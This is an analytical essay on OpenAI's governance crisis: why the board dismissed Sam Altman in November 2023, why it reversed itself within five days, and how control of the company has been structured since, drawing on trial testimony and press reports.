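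- his claim that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review
- his failure to inform the directors before the release of ChatGPT
- his claim about what McCauley had said of Toner
- his claim that, according to the legal department, the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need the safety board's review

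A lawyer's questions supplied these descriptions, and McCauley mostly just agreed, so in her own words they might have sounded milder.

The complaints about India and ChatGPT concern information that Altman allegedly withheld. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that this did not surprise her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information in response to a vigilant board. It is harder to establish whether the vigilance came first at OpenAI. D'Angelo had become more active a few months before the release in November 2022, but the release also gave directors a reason to become more vigilant.

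By contrast, the directors believed the claims about McCauley, the GPT-4 enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo were false. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo was probably the most serious for a board with a safety mission. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from the review, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Directors without technical expertise had to rely on such reviews and on honest reports of them.

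David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board could not accept a false claim of this kind even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume they would prove the facts. His testimony is therefore evidence about a board's duties, but not about what Altman did.

The directors also objected to Altman's role in the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. He emailed the board, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. OpenAI had counted him as an independent director, one with no financial interest in the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that he never received money from the fund and had held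 the position temporarily, because giving it to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had tax disadvantages. His testimony addresses the suspicion that he had profited, but not the complaint that he hadn't told the board.

The remaining complaints concerned Altman's treatment of other executives. Murati testified that he told different people opposite things and set executives against one another. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of similar complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. The list mentions "constant panic" over projects and sudden changes of priority. Murati had given the board many of its reasons for dismissing Altman, but she called her concerns "completely management related" and, according to Khaleej Times, wanted him to remain chief executive.

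In court in May 2026, Altman refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### A memo built on one executive's evidence

Four votes had been enough to dismiss Altman since March, so the departures alone cannot explain why the board waited until November. Altman's critics on the board also had to discover that they agreed. Sutskever had seldom spoken to Toner or McCauley that year. By Toner's account, the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. This fits Warther's model, in which directors keep their doubts to themselves because they think their colleagues are satisfied.

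Sutskever may also have had personal reasons. Press reports said Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces a message in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". A personal grievance would help explain the timing but would not make the complaints false.

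After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman.

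Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she had also raised concerns with the board in the weeks before the dismissal. Some of the memo's claims had passed through several people. One, about why Altman had left the start-up investor Y Combinator, came from Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap, nor did he ask Jason Kwon, who was or had been OpenAI's top lawyer, whether the legal department had really exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

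Sutskever also did not interview Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." The memo recommended that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although no new facts had changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

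The memo freed the board from relying on Altman for information, but made it depend heavily on Murati instead. An executive in her position could be honest and still know only part of a story, especially in disputes that involved her.

Secrecy discouraged the directors from interviewing people to check her account, since anyone they questioned might have told Altman. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Altman and Brockman held only two of the six votes, but Altman needed to win over just one of the other four directors to produce a tie, and secrecy kept him from trying to persuade them.

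### How far to trust the witnesses

The witnesses testified under oath, but most had something to gain or defend. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were explaining a decision that had cost them their seats. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI. Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, worked for his company Neuralink. Robertson and colleagues report that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition. Altman was defending his job against Musk, who owned a competitor and wanted the court to remove him.

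Heath describes texts from November 2023 that put the value of Sutskever's vested OpenAI equity at $4 billion. In 2025, Sutskever still had a stake, which had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had little financial reason to damage the company's chief executive, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. The equity also suggests that he did not want Altman dismissed for money, since the dismissal could have made his stake worth far less.

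Gaps in memory also weaken the evidence. Sutskever testified almost two years after the events and could not remember which directors had left or how he had obtained some of the messages in his memo. Courts and lawyers have also released only parts of the testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted after two weeks of the trial that no decisive document had appeared, and quoted the judge's view that the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

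Press accounts sometimes disagree about what a witness said. Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. Altman is much more likely to be the person she meant, given her 2022 complaints. Accounts also differ on the memo's length. Lawyers questioning Sutskever said it was 52 pages, but The New Yorker in 2026 described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever had compiled with others. The larger figure may include the memo about Brockman or other material.

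Some of the complaints have better support than others. Toner, McCauley and Zilis all said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release. Altman acknowledged holding the position in the startup fund, and Murati had put her complaints about his management in writing more than a year before the dismissal. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is weaker. Murati could testify to what Altman had told her, but Kwon would have to confirm what the legal department had actually advised, and Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review.

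### The decision

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. Loeber, writing two days later, described surprise board meetings on the 17th, one to remove Altman and another to remove Brockman as a director. If Field's date is right, the directors had decided to dismiss Altman before he heard of it.

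Altman testified that when the directors told him he was being dismissed, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. Since Sutskever had also kept the memo from him, Altman apparently had no chance to answer its accusations before the board decided. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

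He also testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". That amounts to putting *q*, the chance of a mass departure, close to zero in the dismissal rule set out earlier. The directors could not have asked the staff without giving up the secrecy that protected the vote.

The board's announcement on 17 November made one specific complaint, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The directors had screenshots that might have supported it, but publishing them would probably have exposed Murati, whom they had just chosen to run the company.

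## Why the OpenAI dismissal lasted five days

Altman was out of his job from noon on Friday 17 November 2023 until late the following Tuesday. Investors, executives, employees and Microsoft all pressed the board to reinstate him, most of them within a day. The best evidence on why the board gave way is therefore the order in which the pressure grew and what the directors did after each increase.

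### The sequence

Much of the detail comes from texts and emails released in Musk's lawsuit. Field and the technology news site GeekWire have published accounts of them.

| Date | Pressure on the board | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Brockman, the research head Jakub Pachocki and a handful of researchers resign. Others say they will. | Dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive |
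| Saturday 18 November | Investors campaign for Altman's return. Microsoft prepares a subsidiary for him. | Discusses taking him back |
| Sunday 19 November | Executives and Microsoft negotiate for his return. Late that night, Microsoft announces that it will hire him. | Stands by its decision and appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive |
| Monday 20 November | Most employees sign a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signs too. | Continues talks, while Shear promises an investigation |
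| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and Microsoft's executives discuss possible new directors. | Agrees to reinstate Altman under a new board |

OpenAI announced the settlement late on Tuesday night in California, when it was already 22 November on the east coast.

Only the board could legally reverse the dismissal. With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained, so reinstating Altman required three votes if all four took part. Sutskever changed sides on Monday, but Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him. Even if D'Angelo had joined Sutskever, Toner and McCauley could have blocked the settlement with a tie. Explaining the reversal therefore requires explaining why at least one of those two accepted terms that removed both from the board.

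### Investors got talks but no reversal

Investors' money was apparently not enough to reverse the dismissal. Investors demanded Altman's return almost at once. On Saturday, Fortune (2023) reported that a pressure campaign by angry investors might have brought him to the brink of reinstatement. Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital reportedly all wanted him back. The directors discussed his return that day, so the campaign probably had some effect, but on Sunday they hired someone else as CEO instead of giving way.

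The investors had already put in their money and could not vote on the directors. Microsoft had stronger contractual rights than the others. According to GeekWire, a 2019 OpenAI memo gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. The examples did not include the choice of chief executive, and a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights".

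Fortune (2023) reported on Monday that both Shear and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, insisted the partnership was solid, although Microsoft could have threatened to withhold computing power. Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft. GeekWire quotes Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. Even without a threat, the directors may have feared that Microsoft would favour Altman's new team over theirs.

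*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI and preparing in case its staff left. Yet Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was still working on Sunday to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft pushed for reinstatement without making anything conditional on it.

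### What employees stood to lose

Money may have influenced the board more through employees than through investors. The dismissal had put in doubt a tender offer that Thrive was due to lead at a valuation of $86 billion. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that nearly 800 employees stood to profit. After Altman returned, the offer went ahead and OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

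If employees wanted to protect their share sale, they would have wanted Altman back from the first day, whatever they thought of the board's reasons, and they did. But they would also have wanted him back if they admired him. Comparing employees who had a lot to sell with those who had little would reveal little about which motive mattered more, even with complete records of their holdings, because about 97% of the staff signed the letter demanding his return. New employees with hardly any equity must have signed at nearly the same rate as those with a lot. This suggests that the sale was not the only motive, but it doesn't show how many employees would have signed without it.

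Sutskever is unusual because he had a very large stake and had voted for the dismissal. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought the equity was worth.

### Why almost everyone signed

About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and saying they might leave for Microsoft otherwise. Field puts the number of signatories at more than 750.

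Some employees were certainly loyal to Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and several researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, but only a handful had done so. Threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and Scott had probably heard about the threats from the people who would benefit from them.

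Other signatories feared what would happen to OpenAI without Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, she understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Murati similarly testified that she backed his return, despite her complaints about him, because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

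Both women explained why they signed the letter years later, in a case where Altman's honesty was at issue, and Campbell was a witness for Musk. But their reasoning matches what the resignation game predicts for employees who expect most of the others to resign, so the letter may be better evidence of fear of a collapse than of support for Altman.

Colleagues could also see who had taken a side. On Saturday night, most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". Field describes an online campaign in which hundreds of them posted hearts to back Altman's return. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had good reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that they simply disagreed with her, but such a fear would have been reasonable, because by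 Monday Altman's return was likely enough that refusing to sign could have had consequences.

Altman's side encouraged the revolt. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The New Yorker later reported that Altman planned his return from his house with the help of Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. In texts with Murati between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, which was meant to reinstate him. The letter was therefore partly a negotiating tactic, and Altman had a say in when to use it, though this does not mean that he wrote it or that the signatures were insincere.

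Most signatories also did not know that Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Her name came first on the letter, which complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had supplied evidence.

### Microsoft's offer let the staff leave together

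Microsoft began preparing its offer a day before the public heard of it. On Saturday at 8:25 p.m., Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. The legal papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people.

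Nadella had his own reasons to move quickly. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. Fortune noted that the announcement came just before the stock market opened on Monday, when investors might otherwise have sold Microsoft's shares. In his deposition, Nadella called the move "definitely not my preferred thing".

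Microsoft's offer was more attractive to the staff than a promise from Altman to start a new company. SemiAnalysis estimated that a new company would have set the team back by more than a year, whereas Microsoft already had the computers and a right to use OpenAI's technology. Employees could also go there as a group. Murati worried on Monday that researchers would leave for "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk. Those employers could have hired many individuals, but the team would have scattered, making its threat to leave much weaker.

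If the outside option was decisive, the board should have held out until the offer appeared and weakened soon afterwards. The timing fits this explanation better than any of the others. On Sunday, investors, executives and Microsoft were all against the directors, who still announced that they stood by their decision. Murati told Altman that night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". By early Monday she was telling Scott that the directors were close to resigning, and on Tuesday they settled.

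However, too much happened on Monday for the timing to prove it. Murati explained her optimism by saying "Ilya signed our petition," so she thought Sutskever's change of heart was what mattered. Scott's reply, "For real this time?", suggests that he had heard similar news before. Altman also knew of Microsoft's plan a day before the staff did, and it seems to have made him a tougher negotiator. When D'Angelo tried to get the other directors to accept a compromise on the board's membership, Altman and Nadella told him it didn't work and that they had to start preparing "plan b".

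### The board explained too little

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, offers a simpler explanation, which is that the directors hardly tried to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, and failed. According to a copy of The New Yorker's investigation on Readwise, they followed legal advice in limiting their public statement to his lack of candour. A message to staff then made their position worse. As quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), it attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees who cared about the mission could reasonably conclude that the board was wrecking the company over a personal quarrel.

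On Sunday the directors gave a slightly more specific reason, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they offered no example. Toner gave a much fuller account the following May, six months after it could have helped the directors (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft also received little warning or explanation. Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, and that the directors gave him no clear answers when he later asked for specifics. He suspected that there had been "jealousies" and called the episode "amateur city". The specialists MacLellan interviewed criticised the board for being small and inexperienced, for leaving out its own chair, Brockman, and for making the announcement on a Friday afternoon, when employees had no time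 to absorb it. Sutskever similarly said that inexperienced directors had rushed the process.

Bad communication explains why, in the first two days, employees assumed the worst and Nadella had no reason to defend the decision. It does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the two executives who knew the board's reasons best both signed the letter. One of them, Murati, had heard those reasons again on Sunday night. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Knowing the reasons was not enough to make the two executives side with the board once the company seemed about to collapse.

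A better explanation of the dismissal might still have worked on Friday, before employees began to expect a mass departure, but the directors would have had to expose Murati as a source or persuade her to speak for herself. Warning Microsoft earlier was risky for a different reason. Nadella was in close contact with Altman, who might have learned of the plan in time to win over one of the four directors.

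### A successor who would not defend the decision

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would be running the company the next day. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, Hagey's reporting revealed that they had been counting on her support. She did not give it. In Toner's account, Murati tended to wait to see how events would turn out, and she was unwilling to go on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati did not realize that her own support would have made it legitimate.

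Toner had an interest in blaming Murati for a plan that failed. The directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare to run the company, and she might have lost the staff's support at once if she had admitted helping to remove Altman. But the directors could have asked her before they acted whether she would defend the dismissal. By Sunday Murati, whom the board had appointed to replace Altman, was trying to undo its decision. She told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him.

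The directors therefore had to find someone else over a weekend. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. The best candidates had the most reason to refuse, because anyone who took the job would inherit a staff that wanted a different leader.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, accepted the job of interim CEO on Sunday. SemiAnalysis noted that he had publicly called for AI progress to slow down significantly, which might have suited a board with a safety mission. But he wrote that the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that he also said the board had handled the dismissal "very badly" and promised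 an independent investigation and a report within 30 days. Dozens of employees announced their resignations after his appointment. By Tuesday he was helping to negotiate Altman's return.

### The talks with Anthropic

The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they discussed the idea on Saturday or Sunday and then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the plan, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, which The Information notes could have put Dario Amodei in charge. Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

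Toner disputed Sutskever's account of her role as soon as his testimony became public, according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, or what the obstacles to a merger were. Microsoft may have been one, since its approval rights covered mergers and it would have had little reason to hand its main AI supplier to a competitor.

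A merger with Anthropic could have given the board a chief executive who had once held a senior post at OpenAI, and a staff able to carry on if OpenAI's employees left. But it would also have confirmed the worst suspicions about the directors, because Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month earlier. Employees who objected to losing Altman were also unlikely to have been calmer about working for a rival.

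### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point he "definitely" did not.

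The nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, and it had no duty to keep the business alive, so Toner's remark was less reckless than it sounds coming from a director of a company worth $86 billion. In terms of the dismissal rule, the two sides disagreed about *D*, the value to the board of an outcome in which the staff leave. The executives assumed that *D* was very low, while her remark implied that it might be higher than the value of having Altman back.

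The board could no longer get *K*, the value of never having dismissed Altman, so it had to compare holding out with *R*, the value of reinstating him, which the earlier example set at 40. For a director who would accept closure if the work really ended, that example had *D* = 65 − 85*r*, where *r* is the chance that the departing staff rebuild the work elsewhere. A director with these values would prefer closing OpenAI to reinstating Altman if *r* is below 25/85, or about 29%.

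Now suppose she is 90% sure that the staff will leave if the board holds out, and that a successor with the staff still in place is worth 80:

| Chance that departing staff rebuild the work (*r*) | *D* | Value of holding out | Value of reinstatement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5 | 59 | 40 | Hold out |
| 90% | −11.5 | −2 | 40 | Reinstate |

In both rows she has the same opinion of Altman and expects the same number of resignations, so the rows differ only in where the staff go. Before Microsoft's announcement, a director could hope that ruining OpenAI would at least reduce the amount of dangerous work. Afterwards, the same people would probably do the same work inside one of the world's largest companies, with no charity overseeing them. Campbell gave this as her reason for signing the letter, although she and Toner seem to have started from similar worries about safety.

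This would explain how directors who did not seem to care on Sunday whether everyone quit could give in on Tuesday without changing their principles. But it is only a reconstruction of their reasoning. Sutskever was paraphrasing Toner from memory almost two years later, and he did not say when the meeting took place.

### What the directors obtained

The directors still had bargaining power because nobody could replace them without their votes. According to The New Yorker, Altman had insisted that everyone who supported his removal should leave the board. However, D'Angelo kept his seat. The other two places on the initial board went to Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. In *The OpenAI outcome is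 pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) described the directors who had acted against Altman as either out or "severely chastened", which is a fair account of what happened to them personally but omits these concessions.

The texts from Tuesday show that Altman regarded the terms as real concessions. Smith thought Summers was "too risky" because Altman's future would depend on him. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He then asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept it too.

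They had already given their views on other candidates. In unredacted texts reported by GeekWire, Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. An earlier GeekWire article described this as close to a "shadow veto". Microsoft had less success with the 13 or 14 people it suggested, none of whom was on the initial board, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

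### Capture or a check on the board

Many critics see these events as the capture of a charity. McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure failed the first time the board relied on it against Altman. People with billions of dollars at stake forced out directors who had no financial stake, and the largest investor helped to vet their replacements. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the candidates Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

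The opposite reading is that the staff provided a check that OpenAI's legal structure lacked. The directors chose who joined the board and answered to no voters. They had removed a successful chief executive on the evidence of a few people, without hearing his side, and would not tell the staff why. Employees have a right to leave an organisation whose leaders they no longer trust, and to warn that they will. Many of OpenAI's staff had joined because of the mission and knew more about the work than the outside directors did.

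This second reading explains the demand for an explanation well, but it explains the employees' other demands less well. Their letter called for the board's resignation and Altman's return, without waiting for an inquiry to establish whether the complaints were true. Employees kept signing it after Shear promised an independent investigation on Monday. They may have doubted that an inquiry commissioned by this board would be fair, or that the company would last 30 days. But people who mainly wanted to hold the directors to account would still have had reason to welcome an inquiry.

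The capture reading also has trouble explaining the employees' role. Investors failed to reverse the dismissal without a credible threat from the staff, and some of the staff who made that threat cared more about safety than money. The reading better explains Tuesday's negotiations. By then the question was who should oversee the chief executive, and he was discussing it by text with his biggest commercial partner. Neither the employees nor the public that OpenAI was meant to benefit had a comparable role in choosing the directors.

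### What might have happened otherwise

The evidence is enough to reject a few explanations. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, since nobody overruled it and its own members had to approve the settlement. Investors' demands alone had not reversed the dismissal by Sunday night. The board's silence about its reasons cannot explain everything either, because Murati and Sutskever knew those reasons and still signed the letter.

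It is much harder to say whether the dismissal would have stood without Microsoft's offer. The board's firmness on Sunday suggests it might have. But employees were already threatening to leave, Google and Musk were ready to hire them, and Sutskever might have changed his mind anyway. The offer, the employees' letter and Sutskever's signature on it all came within hours of one another, so even a detailed timeline cannot separate their effects.

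Murati's public support might have made the biggest difference on Friday, when employees were still deciding what to believe. She could have told them that the complaints came from inside the company and included her own. Toner evidently thinks this would have mattered. Nobody can test that, and some of Altman's supporters would probably have turned on Murati too.

It is equally uncertain how many of the 745 would have gone to Microsoft if the directors had held out. They threatened to leave in the letter, but most hoped they would not have to. Moving them would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion and given it two competing teams to supply with computing power, and Nadella said it could not afford to build a second supercomputer. Some employees might have stayed with Shear after a few weeks of delays, but the directors would have had to risk the company to find out how many.

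## Who has controlled OpenAI since the reinstatement

The settlement of November 2023 left OpenAI with three directors, Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and with Sam Altman as a chief executive who no longer had a board seat. Since then the board has grown, the company has reorganised, and two state attorneys general have obtained commitments about who controls it. Formally, the people who oversee Altman have more specific powers than their predecessors had. But they may not use those powers, or may use them only to approve what he already wants, so their control is visible only when they overrule him and the decision stands.

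### The WilmerHale review

The new board's first task was the investigation that Altman had accepted as part of the settlement. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the journalist Ronan Farrow, who later investigated Altman for The New Yorker, says the departing directors had made it a condition of leaving. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers would oversee the investigation and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

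WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had given its reasons accurately, but that it had hurried, had warned none of the key stakeholders and had not let Altman respond. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

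That last finding is narrow, because many kinds of conduct allow a board to dismiss a chief executive but very few require it to. The summary does not find that Altman had been honest with the directors or that they were wrong to dismiss him, and it omits what he did to lose their trust.

The finding on safety is also hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony that three of the six incidents behind the decision concerned reviews by OpenAI's safety board. Both accounts can be true if the directors doubted Altman's honesty about those reviews but did not believe that any particular model was dangerous. Even then, their doubts would concern safety, because directors who depend on such reviews need to be told the truth about them.

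Farrow says OpenAI kept the review out of writing and gave the public only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. But OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers had "submitted their report". This may refer loosely to an oral presentation, since OpenAI's summary describes several briefings and mentions no document.

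Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish such findings. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that boards like to use law firms because legal privilege protects what the investigators find, and that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interests. OpenAI had further reasons for caution. Murati had given evidence in confidence, and Musk had sued the company eight days before it released the summary, so his lawyers would have tried to obtain any report.

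This defence better explains why there was no public report than why there was no private one. Directors who joined later had to supervise Altman without a full written account of why their predecessors had dismissed him. They depended on what Taylor and Summers chose to tell them, which was a weak position given that the earlier board had complained of being told too little.

Taylor and Summers were also judging the settlement that had given them their seats. A finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis, less than four months after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. But neither man was simply Altman's choice, and Altman had accepted the terms reluctantly. According to OODA Loop, Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith". A board intent on flattering its chief executive would have been unlikely to volunteer that. The directors then declared full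 confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman wanted this outcome, so it does not show whether they would have felt able to decide otherwise.

### How the directors chose their colleagues

Altman regained his board seat on the day the summary appeared. The board also elected three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI (2024) emphasised their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. Altman now had one of seven votes. Before his dismissal he had one of six and Brockman had another, so his formal position on the board was now weaker.

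The sitting directors still elected new ones. If a board's initial independence tends to last, as Graham and colleagues found, the bargaining over the first three seats in 2023 probably mattered more than any later appointment. Altman and Microsoft both took part in that bargaining.

Some later appointees had skills that the old board lacked. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June 2024, followed by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and whose research focuses on the safety and robustness of AI. Kolter can judge many technical claims himself, whereas the directors in 2023 had to rely on Sutskever and Murati to do so.

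### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024, OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan that October. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change it, and in May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

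This is the clearest known case since 2023 of anyone making OpenAI's leaders give up something they wanted, and the pressure came from outside the board. The attorneys general had advantages that the directors of 2023 lacked. They could wait, because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. They owned no stake that a crisis could destroy, and they would not have lost their posts if employees had threatened to leave.

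The reorganisation took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation under its control. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's undertakings in a signed agreement that a San Francisco court can enforce and that neither side can end alone:

- The Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them.
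- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that vote for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

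The Foundation's rights over the company's board come from a special class of shares and last as long as it keeps them. Only the Foundation's directors can decide to give up those shares, and they must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares. Both states' documents call the Foundation's power to appoint company directors "sole" but do not use that word for its power to remove them, so it is unclear whether anyone else could also do so.

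None of the undertakings concerns the choice of chief executive. The company's board can dismiss Altman under the ordinary rules, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace the board. The limits on what directors may consider might make dismissing him harder. If they accepted WilmerHale's view that the 2023 dismissal had nothing to do with product safety, the rule that only the mission counts might not cover the same decision today, and they would also have to weigh shareholders' interests. Directors who believed that a chief executive had lied about a safety review would have good grounds to argue that the rule applied.

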